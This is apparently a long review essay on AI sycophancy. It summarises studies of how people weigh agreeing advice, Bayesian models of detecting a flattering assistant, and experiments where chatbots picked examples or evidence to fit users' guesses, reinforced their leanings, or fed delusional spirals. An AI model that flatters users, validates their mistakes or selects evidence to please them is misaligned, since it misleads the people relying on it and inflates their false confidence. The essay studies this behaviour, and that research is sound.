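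Suppose Fay receives 100 insincere and 100 sincere compliments, and flags 40 of the insincere ones and 20 of the sincere ones. Gus, who overhears them all, flags 80 and 60. Gus catches twice as many insincere compliments, but both distinguish the two kinds equally well, with a d′ of about 0.59. They differ only in response bias (0.55 for Fay and −0.55 for Gus), meaning Gus is more inclined to call any compliment insincere. To show that outsiders are better at detecting flattery, an experiment would have to include sincere praise and count how often each group wrongly dismissed it, not just compare how much targets and onlookers like a flatterer.

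Onlookers aren't always harsh, either. In *When political candidates “go positive”* (2016), 92 Italian students read a speech by an invented candidate. Students whose version called the candidate's rival upright and smart formed a better impression of the candidate than the other students did (4.76 against 4.27 on a seven-point scale), and were no more suspicious of ulterior motives. The praise may not have been the cause, because that version also said the rival would agree about the need for change. But the result fits the idea that onlookers react to what a speaker stands to gain, since politicians seldom benefit from praising an opponent.

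If people spot flattery by asking what the flatterer stands to gain, they may be less suspicious of an assistant's flattery than of a colleague's, even when it is directed at someone else. An assistant has no boss to please and no obvious reward to collect, so people may see no motive for its flattery.

Outsiders can also misjudge whether someone sees through flattery. In studies with 4,612 people, Rogers and colleagues found that observers often thought leaders who did favours for flatterers had fallen for the flattery. The researchers note that such a leader may understand the flatterer's motives and grant the favour anyway. Someone who reads a friend's chat with a fawning assistant could likewise be wrong to assume the friend was fooled.

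Most conversations with assistants have no onlookers. Du and colleagues contrast them with human flattery, which often takes place in meetings or classrooms where others can question or ridicule it. When an assistant praises a user's bad plan, the user will hear an objection only if they show someone the conversation, and they have little reason to do that when the answer already seems right.

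## How do people use advice that agrees with them?

People usually have an opinion before they ask for advice. The advice may change that opinion or only make them surer of it. Psychologists have a standard experiment for measuring how far advice moves an opinion, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of advice that agrees with the person.

### Estimate, advice, estimate

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant known as the judge answers a question, receives an adviser's answer and then answers again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

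weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears that an adviser guessed 140, and settles on 112. The judge has moved 12 of the 40 sweets between the two guesses, so the weight on the advice is 12/40, or 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, adopting it gives 1, and averaging the two guesses gives 0.5.

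Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each of their estimates beside one from another student and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy. On average they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 relied more on their own estimates than on their advisers'. Yet the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, and Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

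Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had found it in earlier experiments, where people discounted both good and poor advice. Although the students in the 2004 experiment discounted the advice they received, it still cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it more weight would have improved their accuracy only slightly.

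Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, they may discount a chatbot's advice less, because the chatbot will give as many reasons as they want.

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own view. In a second experiment, the better-informed half of the students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17, though the less-informed half showed no clear pattern. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found in six later experiments that people also give less weight to advice very close to their own view.

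Discounting distant advice protects people from some bad advice, but it also weakens the effect of honest disagreement. It can make a sycophantic adviser look more influential than an honest one, even when the sycophantic advice leaves the user further from the truth. Suppose the evidence about the jar points to 140, but an assistant that has read the user's guess of 100 says 120. If the user gives this advice a weight of 0.33, they end up at about 107. If the assistant had said 140 and the user had given that a weight of 0.27, they would have reached about 111.

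*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, in tasks such as estimating numbers from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

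Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people trusted advice about a quarrel less when it was labeled as AI-written. People may think algorithms are better at numbers than at family disputes.

### What changes when the advice matches

If the judge first estimates 100 sweets and the adviser also says 100, the weight of advice is undefined, because the formula divides by the difference between the two numbers, which is zero. When the numbers are close, a small revision changes the weight a lot. If the advice is 102, raising the estimate by one sweet raises the weight from 0 to 0.5.

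A judge who keeps the same estimate after receiving advice may still go from fairly sure to nearly certain. Schultze and colleagues treat such shifts in confidence as a second way of using advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* cites their work and two other studies as showing that confidence rises more the closer the advice is to the judge's own estimate.

*Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (2025) reports that participants were more confident when their answer matched the advice. On easy questions, their confidence averaged 79.6 when the two matched and 62.5 when they didn't. On hard questions with correct advice, the averages were 70.0 and 56.5. These gaps probably overstate the effect of agreement, because people whose answers matched correct advice were right and may have had good reason to feel sure.

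Extra confidence can affect what people do next, even if their opinion stays the same. Someone who becomes more certain about opening a café may borrow more, sign the lease sooner, or listen less to the next adviser. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people who were less certain of their first estimate of a patient's risk moved further toward the advice. If the same holds for assistants, a sceptical accountant will find it harder to persuade a user whom an assistant has reassured.

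Agreement can also improve the adviser's reputation. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who can't check an adviser against the facts use their own confidence instead. An adviser then seems reliable when it agrees with something they feel sure about. This fits Carro's finding that people lost trust in a sycophantic assistant when they could check its answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, but an assistant has few chances to lose its reputation when it agrees with its user on questions nobody can check.

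### When agreement is evidence

It is often reasonable to become more confident when someone agrees. Suppose a user has to choose between two options and is 60% sure of their choice. An adviser who is right 70% of the time, and doesn't know what the user thinks, picks the same option. The adviser would do this 70% of the time if the user were right and 30% of the time if the user were wrong. The user's confidence should therefore rise to

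(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78

The calculation works because the adviser is more likely to agree with a correct choice than with a mistake. This difference shrinks if the adviser sometimes just repeats the user's opinion.

| Adviser | Agrees if the user is right | Agrees if the user is wrong | Justified confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 30% | 78% |
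| Repeats the user's view half the time, otherwise independent | 85% | 65% | 66% |
| Always repeats the user's view | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Agreement from an adviser who always repeats the user's view should not change the user's confidence, however knowledgeable the adviser is. An assistant is not independent if the user's opinion affects its answer. The same model might be independent when the user asks a neutral question but not when the user says what they hope to hear.

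People don't seem to adjust well for whether opinions are independent. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in foods, then revised their estimates after seeing other people's. The researchers sampled these opinions either independently or so that they depended on one another. Independent opinions often conflict, but their errors tend to cancel out, whereas dependent opinions can agree simply because they share the same errors. The researchers call this kind of agreement spurious consensus.

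Participants made more accurate estimates after seeing independent opinions but were more confident after seeing dependent ones. In a conference abstract, Yaniv and colleagues (2008) add that participants knew each time how the opinions had been sampled. Participants apparently paid attention to whether the advisers agreed but neglected why they agreed. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, one of the researchers notes that participants had no reason to suspect the advisers of conspiring, so the agreement was comforting.

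*How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025) found that, on average, a consensus persuaded people slightly more when everyone cited different sources than when they shared sources. But most participants found both kinds of consensus about equally convincing, and a few were persuaded more when the sources were shared.

These results don't apply directly to assistants, because the advisers in the calorie experiment were several people whose opinions depended on one another, whereas a sycophantic assistant's answer depends on the user's own opinion. A user who becomes more confident because of such an answer is counting their own opinion twice. Users may recognise this dependence more easily than a hidden link between strangers, since they know what they told the assistant, but the calorie experiment gives little reason to expect them to allow for it.

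Forming an opinion first may be part of why people use advice poorly. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who saw others' estimates before forming their own used them better and were more accurate than people who started with an opinion. They were also less confident and didn't realise they had an advantage.

### What a more sycophantic chatbot does to choices

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University, tests advice given in conversation. In March 2026, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide $1,000 between savings and shares, or how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions straight away and others after about three minutes with a chatbot.

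The baseline chatbot was about as sycophantic as ordinary products. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it. The suggested opening message stated which way the user leaned, so neither chatbot's advice was independent of that leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations that the baseline chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

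In one game, three strangers each decided how much money to put into a shared fund, which the researchers then increased by a fifth and split equally. When one participant was leaning toward giving little, the baseline chatbot pointed out that everyone would end up with less if they all held back, and suggested a moderate amount. The participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been ungenerous in the past. The chatbot called this experience "a valuable guide", and the participant gave nothing. These are only two conversations, but they show how the chatbots differed.

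Conlon and Schwardmann measured influence by comparing people who had leaned in opposite directions. If a chatbot pushes people further the way they were already leaning, the gap between the two groups' choices should grow. Without a chat, that gap was about one standard deviation. The table shows how each chatbot changed the gap and three other outcomes compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

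| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices between people leaning opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence that the right choice lay in a given direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, on tasks with no right answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The baseline chatbot brought people's choices closer together, even though it supported their leanings more often than not. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. The most likely reason choices moved closer is that the chatbot also raised points people had overlooked.

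The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap in choices, but it made people surer of the direction they had started in. The weight of advice can't capture this pattern. A study that recorded only choices and compared this chatbot only with no chat would have found no effect. People who talked to it missed nearly all of the moderating effect that a conversation with the baseline chatbot had.

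It is less clear whether people's extra certainty was misplaced. On the tasks with right answers, both chatbots made people more certain and reduced their errors. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no improvement, yet it raised certainty at least as much as the baseline chatbot did. But the difference in errors between the two chatbots could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The other tasks had no right answers, so we can't judge how certain people should have been.

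The number of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, followed by agreement and then flattery. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants what downsides they saw in AI. The 456 people who named sycophancy responded to the baseline chatbot almost exactly as the other 1,054 did (p = 0.89). With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap in choices shrank by 0.14 standard deviations among those who had named sycophancy and hardly changed among the others. This could mean that concerned users resist heavy sycophancy better, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.06 with adjustments for people and tasks, and 0.33 without them.

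Worrying about sycophancy also doesn't show that someone can detect it, and nobody asked participants whether a particular chatbot had been sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, which might reflect some awareness of the slant or just a less informative conversation.

Most of these decisions involved small sums of money and mattered little to people's pride. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a person's identity or self-image is at stake, as in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

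### Advice from a person or an AI

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how advice influenced a moral decision involving real money. The experiment entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others decided without advice. After exclusions, the experiment included 572 people, some of whom served as advisers.

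The AI affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. As in other experiments, participants recognised the agreement but didn't take it as a warning. They rated the AI 5.68 out of 7 for agreeing with and reassuring them, compared with 4.81 for the human advisers, but also considered the AI much more trustworthy, rational and convincing. The more an adviser of either kind seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was (correlations of about −0.4).

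The AI's higher ratings didn't carry over to behaviour. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Average confidence in the decision was 82.7 after talking to the AI, 83.4 after talking to a person and 78.7 without advice, and these differences weren't significant either. Confidence was about as high with human advisers as with the AI, even though the human advisers agreed with participants far less often.

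This null result rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The figures are compatible with AI advice lowering the average donation by about £10 or raising it by about £1. The experiment also didn't include an AI that gave non-sycophantic advice, so it can't separate the effect of sycophancy from the effect of the facts and arguments the AI provided. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and more than a third of the people with a human adviser didn't believe they were talking to a person. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure only trust, persuasiveness or stated intentions. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were less willing to repair a relationship after sycophantic advice, but nobody checked whether they later apologised.

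Maier and colleagues also ran a version of the counterfactual test. When they asked the model to make the donation decision itself, with no user involved, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. Some accommodation is reasonable when people are deciding how much of their own money to give, but a participant who took the AI's suggestion as an independent opinion would have been mistaken.

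## Could a perfectly rational user tell?

Someone with none of the usual biases could still miss sycophancy. To see why, economists and cognitive scientists imagine a Bayesian, a person who holds each belief with some degree of confidence and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. A Bayesian user has no wish to be right and checks good news as carefully as bad, so vanity and wishful thinking can't explain any sycophancy this user misses.

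### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, start from the fact that a Bayesian who is unsure how good a source is will think better of it when it reports what they already expected. Suppose a tenant is 70% sure that the landlord must return the deposit. The tenant asks an adviser they know is honest, but who is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A good adviser will agree with the tenant 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and a useless one 50% of the time. So agreement raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 55%, and disagreement lowers it to 43%. For a tenant who is 95% sure, the figures are 61% and 32%.

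This is reasonable because the tenant can't look up the right answer and can judge the adviser only against their own belief. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found signs that real people also engage in motivated reasoning, even where a Bayesian would have learned nothing about the source. But Gentzkow and Shapiro's result doesn't depend on motivated reasoning.

They used the result to explain why news organisations slant their reports toward what their customers already believe. Even customers who care only about accuracy will mistake a slanted outlet for a good one, and the slant can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant where customers also get independent evidence of what really happened. People who ask an assistant about a quarrel or a career rarely get such evidence. The same thing can happen with an assistant that doesn't want a good reputation, because training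 on users' ratings rewards whatever earns one.

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish this way of judging a source from an outcome-based one. People can judge a pregnancy test by outcomes, because they eventually find out who was pregnant. When they can't find out, they have to judge a source by how well it fits their beliefs, and their beliefs and their trust can then reinforce each other. In simulated networks of 50 people who adjusted their trust after every report, groups often approached the truth quickly, but some split into lasting camps. Members of each camp came to treat contrary reports as the work of a source that was reliably wrong, which made those reports count in favour of their own view. Nobody in the simulation had any motive to prefer one answer. The researchers do call these agents naive Bayesians,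 because their updating rule ignores some of the ways reports can depend on one another, so a better reasoner might avoid the trap.

### When the adviser might be a sycophant

A user who has heard of sycophancy also has a reason to distrust agreement, since a sycophantic assistant would have agreed anyway. Suppose the tenant who is 70% sure now asks an assistant, and gives even odds that it is an honest adviser, right 80% of the time, or a sycophant that always agrees. The assistant agrees. The chance of this was 90% if the tenant is right (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) and 60% if the tenant is wrong (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1). The tenant's confidence should therefore rise to

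(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78

If the tenant had taken the assistant's honesty for granted, it would have risen to 90%. The tenant should also become more suspicious. A sycophant was certain to agree and an honest adviser had a 62% chance of agreeing, so the probability that the assistant is a sycophant is now

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62) = 0.62

A tenant who is 95% sure they are right expects an honest adviser to agree 77% of the time, so agreement raises their suspicion of flattery to only 56%. Confident users learn least from agreement because they expect any competent adviser to share their view.

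A rational user grows more suspicious if the assistant keeps agreeing. Suppose two users, one more confident than the other, each ask about five separate questions. Each user's confidence is the same on all five, and the assistant agrees every time. An honest adviser would have a 62% chance of agreeing with the less confident user on any one question, but only about a 9% chance of agreeing on all five. For the more confident user, the chance of agreeing on all five would be 27%.

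| | User 70% sure | User 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim after one agreement | 78% | 97% |
| The same, taking honesty for granted | 90% | 99% |
| Suspicion of sycophancy after one agreement | 62% | 56% |
| Suspicion after five agreements on separate questions | 92% | 79% |

A rational user can detect this assistant fairly quickly, but only under assumptions that seldom hold in practice. The user has to track how often the assistant agrees, across questions that may be weeks apart. The questions also have to be about separate issues. An honest adviser who thinks the tenant is right will say so every time they are asked, so repeated agreement about the deposit counts as only one piece of evidence.

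The calculation also assumes that the honest adviser's errors are independent of the user's. If both share a mistaken idea about tenancy law, the adviser will agree even when the user is wrong. Its agreement is then weaker evidence both that the claim is true and that the adviser is sycophantic.

Finally, the user's confidence has to be justified. Someone who feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time will expect an honest adviser to disagree with them on 23% of questions. The adviser will actually disagree on 38%, and the user may conclude that the adviser is incompetent. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) modeled people who judge sources against their own slightly biased reasoning. They found that small biases can produce large differences in whom people trust, and can make people overconfident in their own reasoning.

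### Assistants that agree selectively

In the example, a single disagreement would prove that the assistant was honest, because the only alternative was a sycophant that never disagrees. In practice, even assistants that are often sycophantic sometimes disagree with their users.

Suppose a user is trying to distinguish an honest adviser from an assistant that repeats the user's view half the time and answers honestly otherwise. The assistant agrees with the less confident user on 81% of questions, compared with 62% for the honest adviser. If it agrees on four of five questions, this user's suspicion rises from 50% to only 59%. The more confident user's suspicion falls to 47%, because the one disagreement is stronger evidence of honesty than the four agreements are of flattery. The first user would typically need nearly 30 questions to reach 92% suspicion, and the second about 55.

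The test works even less well if an assistant is sycophantic mainly on certain subjects. Anthropic examined requests for personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. In the results quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A user who has watched Claude correct their spreadsheets for months has good evidence about how it responds to spreadsheets. If they apply that evidence to advice about their marriage, they will trust Claude too much, even if they calculate the probabilities correctly.

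Sycophancy may also be most common where users are least able to check the answer. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models keep their position when it reflects a widely shared norm and change it when a choice sounds personal. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models were more likely to switch to the answer a prompt favoured when their original answer was wrong, and takes this as a sign that they switch when they lack confidence. If so, someone who tests an assistant on questions with well-known answers would see it when it is least sycophantic.

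*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models advisers who want to appear well informed. In one version, an adviser who knows nothing may deliberately go against what the listener expects, because agreeing too often would look like pandering. An assistant's disagreements can also make it seem less eager to please, even if they aren't deliberate. If it criticizes a user's punctuation and then endorses their business, the criticism makes the endorsement more convincing.

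### Learning that a source is slanted

People can learn to recognise some kinds of bad source quite well, but they have particular trouble recognising slant. In *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), 123 people played citizens of an alien planet who had to decide whether a blue or a green policy was better. They consulted four news stations, each with a panel of five experts. One station was helpful, one was random, and one usually endorsed the wrong policy. The fourth was slanted toward blue. Each of its experts had a 90% chance of endorsing blue when blue was better, and a 50% chance of endorsing it when green was better.

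If three of the slanted station's five experts backed blue, a Bayesian who knew about the slant would be about 81% sure that green was better. After 28 rounds, with the right answer revealed each time, participants were on average nearly undecided in this case. They had noticed part of the slant, or perhaps only some of them had noticed it, since most people's responses to this station stayed within the range of their responses to the others.

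Another 111 people saw the votes of a second panel instead of the right answer. They knew that this panel's experts were right 75% of the time. These participants still distinguished the helpful station from the random one, and they learned to distrust the one that pointed the wrong way. But they showed no detectable adjustment for the slant. An ideal Bayesian did nearly as well with this feedback as with the right answers, so the feedback contained enough evidence for someone who could use it fully. In both experiments, participants trusted the slanted station less than the helpful one but still rated it fairly highly.

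Participants had no opinions to defend because the policies were imaginary, whereas users of a sycophantic assistant usually have some, and many get less feedback than even the second group. People may also find it hard to ignore a source they have reason to distrust. In one experiment in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants tried to find the better of two slot machines using reports that were sometimes lies, and they learned even from reports with no credibility.

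### Examples that fit the guess

An assistant can also mislead a rational user without giving any verdict, by choosing which examples to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

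Suppose the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and the assistant offers 8-10-12 as another example. This fits both the guess and the true rule, which allows any three even numbers. If the numbers go no higher than 20, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, including those with repeats, and only eight of them go up by two. If the assistant picks at random from the sequences the rule allows, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the player's rule as under the true one. A Bayesian who believes the example was random should therefore become much surer of the wrong rule. But if the assistant chose the example to fit the guess, it would have offered something similar under either rule, and the player has learned nothing about which rule is right.

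Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. A Bayesian revises their belief in each hypothesis, h, after seeing data, d, according to

new belief in h ∝ probability of d if h is true × old belief in h

If the data come from the true process, the user's belief converges on the truth, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses they consider. If the assistant instead generates data from whatever hypothesis the user proposes, the beliefs of a large group of users will on average stay where they started, but each individual will grow more certain of the hypothesis they happened to name. This happens even without confirmation bias, as long as users mistakenly believe that the assistant's examples don't depend on their guess.

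In the experiment, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each round, players stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Of these players, 504 gave a final guess and 512 gave a final rating.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
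| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, which had no instructions to please them. A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise players' thinking but none about examples, and 11.8% of its players found the rule. The difference from the default chatbot could easily be chance, but there is no sign that praise kept players from finding the rule.

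The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the examples fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 when the examples contradicted them. With random examples, about seven in ten players still failed, but on average those who failed had lost most of their confidence in their wrong answer.

Some of the comparisons are less conclusive than the headline figures make them look. The discovery rate was much higher with random examples than with the default chatbot (by 23.6 points, with a margin of error of about 10), but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. Among those they had planned, the difference in discovery between fitting and contradicting examples could be due to chance. They describe the default chatbot and the chatbot whose examples fitted players' guesses as statistically equivalent,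 but their test for discovery allowed a gap of up to 11.9 points, which is generous when both rates are below 10%. More people dropped out when the examples were random. In that group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. Even if a sixth of the random group dropped out and would all have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

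It's also unclear why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have taken a player's guess as a request to verify it, which would be misunderstanding the task more than trying to please. The experiment measures influence rather than detection, because nobody asked the players whether they noticed that the examples followed their guesses.

### Simulating a delusional spiral

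Some chatbot users have become convinced of outlandish things after very long conversations, such as that they had made a great scientific discovery. Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy could do this to a rational person. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they simulated 100-round conversations about a claim that is either true or false.

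The simulated user starts out undecided. In each round, the user expresses a view and the assistant replies with a piece of evidence. With a fixed probability, π, the assistant is sycophantic and picks the evidence that best supports that view. Otherwise it is impartial and reports a fact chosen at random. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each setting and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer, an outcome they call catastrophic spiralling.

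They tried two remedies. The first restricted the assistant to true facts, so that it could select evidence but not invent it. The second told users exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its evidence, but not how often it does so (π). These informed users begin by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revise their estimate of π together with their belief about the claim.

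| | Assistant can invent evidence | Assistant reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| User assumes it is impartial | Sycophancy causes spiralling | Less spiralling, but still an increase at π = 0.1 |
| User knows it may be sycophantic | Much less spiralling; above the impartial level for π from 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 | Less than for an uninformed user; above the impartial level from π = 0.2 |

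Informed users did best against the most sycophantic assistants. When nearly every reply supports whatever the user has just said, the user soon notices, discounts the replies and stays close to undecided. An assistant that is sycophantic a third of the time is harder to handle, because most of its replies are worth listening to. On average, informed users moved toward the truth with such an assistant, but a few happened to receive a run of misleading evidence that looked honest. Restricting the assistant to true facts made it more misleading to informed users, probably because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones.

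Chandra and colleagues compare this to what economists call Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor who chooses what evidence to present can win more convictions even when the judge knows the prosecutor is being selective, because the evidence is still somewhat informative and the judge can't sensibly ignore it.

The word "ideal" in the paper's title fits the informed users better than the others. Users who assume impartiality calculate correctly but are wrong about the assistant, much like the players who took fitted examples for random ones. For informed users, probability theory limits how often they become confident of the wrong answer. If they understand the assistant's strategy correctly and start out undecided, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the values of π they thought possible. This is because evidence that is 99 times more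 likely under the wrong answer can turn up at most 1 time in 99 when the right answer holds. Chandra and colleagues point out that small rates still matter at this scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

In the simulation, how often users spiralled depended on the assistant and on what the user knew, and informed users seldom spiralled. Popular accounts have overstated this result. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, calls the simulation a formal mathematical proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is at first.

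The simulation also involved no real people, who could do better or worse than the simulated users. Few users know how a sycophantic assistant selects its evidence, and nobody revises two sets of probabilities in their head for 100 rounds. But real users can stop early, look something up or talk to a friend, while the simulated user hears only from the assistant. Real assistants can also raise points that users had overlooked, as the baseline chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* probably did. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people with delusional beliefs. The logs fit a model in which user and chatbot influence each other, but such records can't establish what caused the beliefs.

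## Does knowing about the flattery reduce its effect?

In the simulated long conversations, users who knew that an assistant might be sycophantic rarely became sure of something false. Real people may benefit less from knowing. Marketing researchers had already found that people can recognise flattery as insincere and still respond to it.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, had people read a leaflet from a new clothes shop that complimented their sense of style. The shop knew nothing about its readers and obviously wanted their business. People discounted the compliments because of this motive when they had time to think, but they evaluated the shop more favourably when they had to answer within seconds. Chan and Sengupta call the considered judgment the explicit attitude and the quick reaction the implicit attitude.

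They explain the difference with a dual-attitudes account, in which a person who changes their mind doesn't always erase their first evaluation. The compliment produces an immediate warm reaction, the implicit attitude. The reader then remembers what the shop wants and forms a cooler judgment, the explicit attitude, but the warm reaction remains. Because the cooler judgment takes effort to recall, the warm reaction can take over when the person is hurried or isn't thinking about the shop's motives. In later experiments, the implicit attitude affected people's behaviour more than the explicit one did. The gap between the two attitudes shrank when people had already had a chance to feel good about themselves, which fits the idea that flattery works by meeting a wish for self-esteem.

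If the same thing happens with assistants, someone who dismisses ChatGPT's praise for their café plan may still feel more warmly about the plan a month later. But Chan and Sengupta measured attitudes toward a shop, not people's opinions of their own plans or conduct. The leaflet also offered only compliments, whereas an assistant gives reasons for its praise, so a user who dismisses the compliment still has the reasons to consider.

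### When the adviser admits to a bias

Research on conflicts of interest shows how people use advice when they know the adviser has a reason to mislead them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the people whose advisers earned more for high estimates learned how the advisers were paid.

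Disclosure left the people receiving advice worse off. Advisers who knew that their incentive was public gave suggestions about $4 higher than advisers who could keep it secret. People discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

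A warning above the chat window doesn't make a chatbot exaggerate more, unless the warning is also part of its instructions. But users who know that its advice is biased still have to guess how much to discount it, and they could guess wrong. In later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, disclosure made people trust an adviser less but follow the advice more, partly because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. Users may feel less of this pressure with a machine.

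### Four versions of a chat about a quarrel

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports the most direct test of warnings about sycophancy. The researchers had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel they had been in. The chatbot was like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. One group saw no label, and each of the other groups saw a different label in a banner throughout the conversation.

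The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares showing each banner with showing no label. Effects are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. This is unrelated to d′, which measures detection. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

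| | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of returning | No detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

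The plain AI label had no measurable effect. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

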